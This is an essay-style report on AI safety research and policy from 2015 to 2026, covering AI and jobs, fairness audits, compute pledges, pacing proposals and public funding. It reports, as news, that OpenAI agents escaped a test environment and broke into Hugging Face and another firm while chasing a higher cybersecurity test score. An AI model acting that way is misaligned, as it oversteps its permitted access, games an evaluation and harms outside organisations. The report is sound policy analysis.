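Frey and Osborne gave a horizon of "perhaps a decade or two", and the first decade has passed. It is still hard to say whether they were right, because they estimated which jobs computers could do, not how many employers would find it worthwhile to replace people. The order in which they expected jobs to be automated looks doubtful in one respect, since they thought creative intelligence would hold automation back, and chatbots have since become good at writing and programming.

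Economists can now measure some of what Frey and Osborne had to forecast. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample included 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks.

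They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives

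0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

so employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It came mainly from reduced hiring rather than from people leaving or losing their jobs, and experienced workers showed nothing comparable.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates. They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 only with earlier summers. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reported that the rate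 was 7.3 percent, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added almost two points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase over earlier summers. The graduates also did not do significantly worse than older graduates or people their own age without degrees.

Both results can be true. Suppose there were 100 young workers, 50 in exposed jobs and 50 in other jobs. If five people who would have become programmers became electricians instead, the first group would shrink to 45 and the second would grow to 55. Nobody would be unemployed, but exposed employment would be 18 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, because each switch shrinks one group and enlarges the other. So the 19 percent gap does not mean that 19 percent of these young people are out of work.

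Switching cannot fully explain the payroll data, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 percent while employment in every older group grew. But some young workers may have found work at firms outside the sample, which includes few very small employers. The household survey covers far fewer young workers than the payroll records do, so it could miss a moderate effect. A result that is not statistically significant does not prove there was no effect.

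Government records support the finding about hiring. *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the Census Bureau, compares industries within each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, after adjustment for other factors. Hiring dropped immediately, which casts doubt on AI as the cause, because few companies can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

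The economist David Deming thinks AI did not start the fall in junior hiring, and he suspects remote work did. He told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on how remote work could have this effect, which found that training a junior employee costs more when her colleagues are at home. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people in an occupation could work remotely.

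Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap they found remains after they control for remote work, and that it kept widening through mid-2026. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks, which remote work would not predict. They acknowledge that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT and that it shrinks when they control for education. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They call all their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

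*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of the AI programming assistant GitHub Copilot, comes closest to isolating a cause. It uses the dates of firms' scheduled contract reviews, which led some firms to adopt Copilot earlier than others. Assuming that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the study attributes their effect to the firms that adopted it because of a review, and estimates that these firms cut technical hiring by 29 percent. Their quarterly hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while their hiring of experienced software engineers and of systems and infrastructure engineers did not change.

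Remote work is unlikely to explain this result, because it has no obvious connection with the date of a contract review. But the result covers only one tool, one kind of work and those firms whose adoption depended on the review. It also does not show what happened to the people these firms did not hire.

Through mid-2026, AI had not caused job losses visible across the American economy. Young workers in jobs that rely on written knowledge were the first to find fewer openings. In programming, AI tools probably caused some of the decline, but economists cannot yet say how much of the wider gap is due to AI, or whether it will grow. The 2015 list also included the question of which policies would help, from apprenticeships to a basic income, but none of these studies tests one.

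### Where fairness research came from

The short-term part of the 2015 list mentions race and gender once, in a warning that automation might widen income gaps along those lines. Russell and colleagues also asked how systems that interpret data from surveillance cameras, phone lines and emails would affect the right to privacy, but not whether such systems would work equally well for everyone.

In December 2014, a month before the open letter, computer scientists and legal scholars held a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at one of the field's main conferences. Their work drew on discrimination law, privacy research and the social study of technology, and did not depend on arguments about superintelligence. By 2018 the subject had its own conference.

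The best-known study from that first conference is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft. They tested commercial software from three companies that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Lighter-skinned faces made up about 80 percent of one existing test set and 86 percent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by gender and skin tone.

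| Company | Error, all faces | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

A program's overall error rate can hide a fault like this. If darker-skinned women make up 5 percent of a test set, and the program is wrong about 35 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else, its overall error rate is only 2.7 percent. An engineer who looked only at that figure would think the program worked well.

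The companies responded with new versions of the three products, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found much lower error rates when they retested them for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to about 1.5 percent, though IBM's was still around 17 percent. Few studies in AI safety have had such a direct effect on products already in use. But a more accurate program is not necessarily more beneficial, since a government can use it to watch people more effectively.

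The fault is closely related to distributional shift, one of the five topics of *Concrete Problems*. Amodei's examples included photo software that mislabelled Black people. He could have studied the same program as Buolamwini, but his interest would have been why it fails on unfamiliar cases, while hers would have been whom the failures harm.

### Present and distant harms

Relations between the two groups have often been poor. In 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, argued in a New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that worry about superintelligence distracted from harm AI was already doing in workplaces and courts. She suggested that affluent white men might see a superintelligent machine as the greatest threat because present systems rarely hurt them. The journal Nature made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about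 tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

Critics make several complaints about the focus on future AI dangers, and each needs different evidence. One is that legislators and reporters have limited time, and a story about extinction is more exciting than one about a faulty benefits system. Another is that donors can spend the same money only once. A third is that if the danger lies in a future machine, the company selling today's product can present itself as a guardian against disaster and avoid questions about whom the product has already harmed.

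People worried about catastrophe reply that concern about one kind of harm need not reduce concern about another. A regulator with the power to inspect a system before its release could check it for both discrimination and dangerous abilities. On this view, both groups have more reason to compete for funding with work on AI capabilities than with each other. Many of those worried about catastrophe also do not think it is distant. Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years will not accept that work on catastrophic risks can wait until present harms are solved.

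Economists have kept studying whether AI is harming workers now, even as others talked about extinction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite about two dozen other studies from 2025 and 2026 on AI and employment. Talk of extinction probably did not reduce this research, because most of these economists specialise in labour and would never have worked on superintelligence.

The complaint about money has some merit within a single budget. Open Philanthropy ranked unemployment and inequality below misuse and accidents in 2016. But if it had not been worried about advanced AI, it would probably have spent the money on biosecurity or another of its existing causes, and much of it is unlikely to have gone to audits of face-analysis software. So most of the money that safety researchers received would not otherwise have gone to fairness researchers.

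The AI safety and AI ethics research communities mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over 80 percent of collaborations were within the same community, and about 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two.

The significance of the 80 percent figure depends on the sizes of the groups. If people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would be between members of the same group if the groups were equally large, and 68 percent (0.8² + 0.2²) if one were four times as large as the other. The small number of papers connecting the communities is more worrying, because most of the contact could end if a few researchers changed jobs. Still, separation doesn't show that one group is distracting from the other,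 since two groups that never write papers together may each be getting plenty of money and attention.

The complaint about responsibility may be the most important. It is also the hardest to test, because it concerns how companies and governments respond to warnings, which can't be determined by counting papers or grants.

### Research on sharing the benefits

The 2015 letter promised benefits as well as warning of pitfalls, and the Asilomar principles called for sharing the benefits broadly. There are no good figures for spending on research into how to share them, partly because it is hard to decide what to count. A company that develops an AI system to find new drugs is doing research with large potential benefits, and it has customers who will pay. Research on whether patients in poor countries will ever get those drugs has no such customers, and budgets may list it under health, development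 or economics without mentioning AI.

The funders most closely connected with the 2015 letter clearly gave less to research on distributing AI's gains than to AI safety research. FLI's first competition gave Michael Webb $76,318 to study taxes in an automated economy, less than a quarter of Russell's grant for learning human preferences. Coefficient Giving has reported yearly totals for its AI safety work, but there is no comparable figure for research on distribution. Other foundations and governments fund some of that research, so the true amount could be large.

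The neglect of research on benefits does not by itself settle whether it should have had more attention. Companies have a strong incentive to create benefits, and governments already have taxes, schools and health services to spread them, whereas nobody had an established way to control a machine more capable than people. But markets may not be enough. In Horvitz's 2014 example, hospitals left useful methods unused, and a more capable system would not have helped because someone had to find out why the hospitals were slow to adopt them.

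Measuring AI's benefits is itself a research problem. Russell and colleagues asked in 2015 whether real GDP per person would remain a good guide to them in a heavily automated economy. If a student replaces a $50 lesson with an equally good free one from a chatbot, she is $50 better off, but GDP is $50 lower until she spends that money on something else.

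## Calls for budget shares and limits, 2023 to 2026

The Asilomar principles of 2017 set no ratio between investment in AI and funding for research on its beneficial use. From 2023, some signatories of the 2015 letter went beyond calls for funding and asked companies to pause, then to reserve a fixed share of their budgets for safety, and eventually to prepare to slow down.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

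In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell, Bengio, Musk, Tegmark and Tallinn. Selman, who had not been very worried about an AI takeover in 2015, also signed. The signatories still wanted public money for safety research, but now also asked for regulation and for independent audits before training.

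FLI suggested measuring a system's power by the computation used to train it. That is a sensible proxy, but OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so outsiders had no exact limit to hold anyone to. No pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so it might have complied for six months without changing its plans. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

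On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Horvitz and Norvig, who had both sounded less worried in earlier years, also signed.

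Like the 2015 letter, the statement was easy to sign. It called for no particular action, so there was no compliance to measure. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". Critics pointed out that some signatories were still funding the research they warned about, and suspected them of seeking publicity or favourable regulation.

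### A third of the research budget

The first prominent demand for a specific budget share came in October 2023. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, with twenty-five authors, including Russell.

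They described a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, which is a little generous. If the other two-thirds goes to capability research, safety gets half as much. It would still be a large change, since they cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, though those estimates don't measure spending. Their list of qualifying work was also broad. It included reducing bias and defending against cyberattacks, so a company with a large security department could count a lot of its existing work.

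Bengio and colleagues set no deadline and did not say how to calculate the one-third share or who should check it, so outsiders cannot tell which companies, if any, comply.

A share for safety also acts as a mild limit on capability research. The economist Li Gan has worked with figures that make this easy to see. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an imaginary laboratory that uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Safety therefore gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research, or about 9 percent. A third would be about 18 points. If the extra 13 all come from capability research, its share falls to about 37. In the model, the pace of progress varies with the square root of the computing power behind it, so capability research would slow to

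√(36.7 / 50) ≈ 0.86

of its previous speed at the same level of capability. The demand for a third was thus already a request to go about 14 percent slower, unless the money came from customers or new investment.

Gan also calculated how much extra safety research might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In one scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed, and diverting computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51 percent. In a milder scenario, the probability falls from 25 to 14 percent. In both scenarios, the extra research cuts the accumulated danger roughly in half, which raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe to about its square root (√0.25 = 0.5 and √0.75 ≈ 0.87). But the model assumes a rate at which safety research reduces danger, a number nobody could supply in 2015. Gan describes the results as conditional on a scenario,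 not as estimates of the real probability.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mainly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Leike wrote that 20 percent was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

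It was unclear what the 20 percent was a share of. "Secured to date" suggests a fixed quantity, the computing power OpenAI had or had contracted for in July 2023. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported 20 percent of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

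Suppose OpenAI could use 100 units of compute in the first year, and its supply doubled each year after that, to 200, 400 and 800 units. The total would be 1,500 units, and the readings would differ as follows.

| Reading of the promise | First year | Four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 supply every year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 supply every year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
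| 1% of the 2023 supply for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of everything, including later purchases | 20 | 300 | 20% |

Alignment would get fifteen times as much under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Under the third reading, OpenAI could have given alignment one unit in the first year without yet breaking its commitment.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which was less than a year old, and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. On 21 May, the day after the demand for a third appeared in Science, Kahn reported in Fortune, citing six unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20 percent. The sources said that the team had depended on an ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team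 had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

This is good evidence that the team was short of computing power. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because it promised the computing power for the problem of superintelligence alignment, not only for the team. OpenAI had said it expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could have counted alignment work elsewhere in the company. The four-year period also does not formally end until July 2027.

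Deciding what counted as alignment work would have been hard even with full records. OpenAI had excluded its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. But it planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then scale it up with vast amounts of compute. Training a system to do alignment research is hard to separate from training one to do AI research in general, so OpenAI could have recorded the same training run as either safety or capability work.

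OpenAI also did not announce how it would report its progress, so the public depended on people willing to talk. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The next month, current and former employees of several AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which asked for protection for staff who raise concerns.

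An auditor could check a promise that fixed the base, the years and the definition of safety work, though the definition would remain the hardest part. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. A share reserved for serving customers is therefore easier to check than one reserved for safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one way to enforce a temporary pause, making companies use all of their compute to run models, so that no one has to classify their research.

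### Why research alone no longer seemed enough

In 2014 Russell opposed regulating basic AI research. By 2024 he had signed the pause letter and written, with Hinton and Bengio, that governments must be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

One reason for these calls was that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, according to Bengio and colleagues. Even if safety research had doubled every year, which is fast for any field, it would have shrunk by a third each year relative to that investment. They did not know whether technical work could solve the main problems in time, and some of the problems might need breakthroughs that funding could not guarantee by a given date.

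Competition can also discourage companies from using safer methods. Researchers can invent such a method, but they cannot make a company use it. If the method delays a product by three months, a company that adopts it alone may lose customers to its rivals. A rule that binds all of them makes that loss much smaller. The Superalignment team had a similar problem inside a single company, since its researchers could not make managers give them chips that other projects wanted.

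Bengio and his co-authors therefore wanted rules that would tighten automatically as AI systems reached certain capabilities. Before taking a dangerous step, a developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Safety cases still depend on research, because developers can't make them until the methods for showing that a system is safe have been developed.

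In October 2025, FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories again included Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, also signed. The statement set no test for when a system would count as superintelligent, and no threshold for scientific agreement or public support. A year later, OpenAI was still planning for superintelligence.

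### Pacing the Frontier

The next large appeal came from employees of AI companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, who published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. A copy of the list from that day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 and named among the signatories Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Sutskever, who had since founded Safe Superintelligence.

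Employees of US frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means AI systems building the next ones. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. Anyone can check whether a government supports such an effort, but the request included no date or sum.

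A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the model-sharing company Hugging Face and at least one other firm while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had rattled Altman, who said that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI's official response, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put this further off, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work. Fortune (2026) reported that by September OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents, but that both were also said to be working on more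 powerful models.

Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, published the most detailed plan from a company leader that month. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Such evaluators could address much of the reporting problem in OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, since they could check records instead of waiting for someone to resign.

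Amodei thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument about pauses, but it is in tension with *Concrete Problems*, in which he and his co-authors had argued that much weaker systems were already worth studying. It also leaves out what governments could have done during a pause in 2023, such as setting up the inspections he now wanted.

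The American government's main response was a voluntary agreement with leading companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), officials and company leaders set deadlines on 3 December for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The United States also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. State legislators were more alarmed. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot". Auditors and a hotline may make a later slowdown easier to verify, but they don't limit how fast companies may develop AI.

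### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted legislation to slow it. One proposed rule would make a company wait before using a new model to help build better ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic would begin with 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei's plan would let government block a training run as well as a release.

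The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had signed the 2023 letter, found the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain. Both figures are upper limits, since the company can keep working with its older models during each wait. Safety researchers do get a short head start with the new model, because the rule exempts their work.

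OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of thresholds. It suggested basing these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

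perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words in the test and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word before seeing it. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better one that gives each 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity takes little computation and gives a single number, but companies could compare results only if they used the same text and divided it into words in the same way. Further training can also make a model much better at a dangerous task, such as hacking, without making it much better at predicting ordinary text.

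OpenAI promised to publish its own perplexity figures over time. It also said it had paused training its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". But Parekh found no enforcement and no role for government in OpenAI's proposal, so compliance would depend on each company, as it had with the 20 percent.

### The case against limits

Some people who take the risks seriously have doubts about limits. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, agree that AI may soon automate AI research, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress or endanger people. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues write that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They worry that governments would regulate badly, handicap the more cautious companies and countries, or create an agency that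 concentrates power in a few firms. They prefer measures that would be worth having even if the danger turns out to be small, such as more transparency and better defences. If AI research crossed a dangerous threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a one-year slowdown would also lead to many preventable deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Whether a slowdown is still justified depends on how much a year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, and on whether less careful developers use the year to catch up. Amodei cites the risk that they will catch up as a reason for Anthropic to stay near the front. thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company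 can set an example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this works to some extent.

A voluntary limit is also hard to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see the new one. The post accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. This objection is strong against limits that companies police themselves and weaker against limits that outside evaluators check, though the evaluators would still need a definition of safety research.

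Others think research and ordinary regulation are enough. Governments test aircraft and medicines before sale, and courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, but nobody limits how fast aeronautics or chemistry can advance. This approach works well when the danger begins with the sale and the damage is small enough to compensate. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before any customer was involved, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. Hugging Face could still sue, but a court cannot compensate anyone for the kind of disaster the 2023 signatories had in mind.

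## Government funding and the Singapore research list

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American government, published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. One of the plan's seven strategies was to make AI systems safe and secure. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million for research on the safety of systems that learn, a quarter of it from a private donor. Britain founded a public institute for AI safety the same year, and now gives it several times as much money as the closest American equivalent gets from the United States government.

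### The American plan

Officials wrote the plan quickly. The White House set up a subcommittee on AI in May 2016, and in June the subcommittee asked a federal computing-research group to draw up the plan, according to the National Science and Technology Council. That summer the White House co-hosted public workshops, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control and one in New York on social and economic effects. It also asked for written comments and received 161, according to slides from the HPC User Forum, a group for users of high-performance computers.

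Two of the seven strategies matched the concerns of the 2015 letter. Strategy 3 was to understand and address AI's ethical, legal and societal implications, and Strategy 4 was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. Both appear in the *2016–2019 Progress Report* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. The Select Committee on AI, a group of senior officials, kept all seven strategies when it revised the plan in 2019. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reports that officials again found them broadly valid, so safety stayed in the plan under three presidents from two parties.

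Federal News Network reported that the plan set objectives for agencies to pursue as far as their missions and budgets allowed, but no agenda for any particular agency. An agency could therefore spend nothing on safety and still follow the plan. Strategy 4 combined safety with security, so an agency could also count protecting an AI system from hackers as work on that strategy, even if nobody checked whether the system had the right goal.

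### NSF's programme on learning systems

In 2015, FLI told applicants that a good project for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for NSF money. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for some of the same work. It planned about nine awards a year for two years, with $10 million available each year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

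Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme. NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in any proposal, which separated funders from applicants more clearly than FLI's competition had.

Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, list their assumptions about its surroundings, and describe how they would test it. Russell and colleagues used a similar form in 2015, in which a system meets its requirements if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. A delivery drone team might promise, for example, that the drone will stay at least two metres from people as long as its camera works and the wind is below 40 kilometres an hour.

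NSF accepted experiments as well as mathematical proof, because checking a learning system against every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". Experiments also have limits. If the drone fails on a fraction *p* of its flights, the chance that it completes *n* independent test flights without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 flights, the team needs

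(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which means about 30,000 flights without a single failure. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. NSF therefore also wanted methods for monitoring systems in use, to catch hazards nobody had foreseen.

NSF excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy. This partly addressed Open Philanthropy's 2017 worry about researchers relabelling their existing work. NSF also excluded research on protecting learning systems from adversaries, so the programme did not cover jailbreaks.

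NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $990,000 each. That was roughly six times the average FLI research grant of 2015. Even if a university charges 50 percent overhead, each award pays for about $660,000 of research, enough to employ a small team for several years.

Most of the projects were about robots, vehicles, power grids or learning methods for such systems. A Princeton team planned software that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. Researchers at the University of Virginia wanted to find rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail. Only two of the eleven were clearly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, was on fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. The other, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois, was on checking what AI programs generate.

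These were reasonable choices, since a car or a power grid can kill people when it fails. But NSF issued the call three months after ChatGPT came out, and language models have since caused much of the concern about AI safety. Some of the methods may also apply to language models, such as those a Wisconsin team planned for recognising data unlike a system's training data. The larger projects could last four years, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results. NSF has archived the call.

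In late 2026, *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, put the budget of the US agency that tests advanced AI models at $10 million a year. That figure excludes research that NSF, DARPA and other agencies fund, but it is still very little for the country where most of the leading AI companies are based. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times as much to its AI work.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

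Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as Cummings noted in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (2026). It tests the most powerful models before companies release them and has recruited over 100 technical staff. According to Mint, it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, more than any other agency of its kind.

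Five months after its renaming, the AI Security Institute launched a fund for alignment research in *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Its interests still extended beyond hackers and terrorists, despite what the new name might suggest. The institute asked applicants how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Russell and colleagues had listed similar questions under control and validity in 2015.

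The institute also runs two smaller schemes. Through *Strengthening AI Resilience*, it announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting critical infrastructure and other systems society depends on, such as healthcare and financial markets. Cummings put the total at about £4 million. The other, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute wants applicants to propose research that would not happen without its funding. That is the right test for a funder, but every applicant has an incentive to claim their project meets it. FLI had the same aim in 2015 and only partly met it.

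The Alignment Project is much larger. It started with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. That works out to an average of about £450,000, and grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Winners can also get computing power and advice from the institute's alignment researchers. They haven't had the money long enough to publish much.

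The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists Canadian and Australian public bodies among its backers, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several foundations. Companies have a good reason to pool money. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI systems would cost £10 million to develop and be worth £3 million to each of five companies. None would pay for it alone, although it is worth £15 million to them together, and each would prefer the others to pay. A government can solve the problem by collecting contributions or by paying for the research itself.

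The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because the institute tests models from companies that support its fund. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the total, so losing its money would leave a noticeable gap. The conflict is milder than if the companies paid for the tests, because the money goes to outside researchers, but those researchers may still hesitate to criticise a company that helps fund them.

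In February, the organisers expected to open a second round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute was telling researchers it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Gaps like this make it harder for a new field to keep people. A professor can hire someone for the length of one grant, but a young researcher who wants a career in alignment needs to know that more funding will follow.

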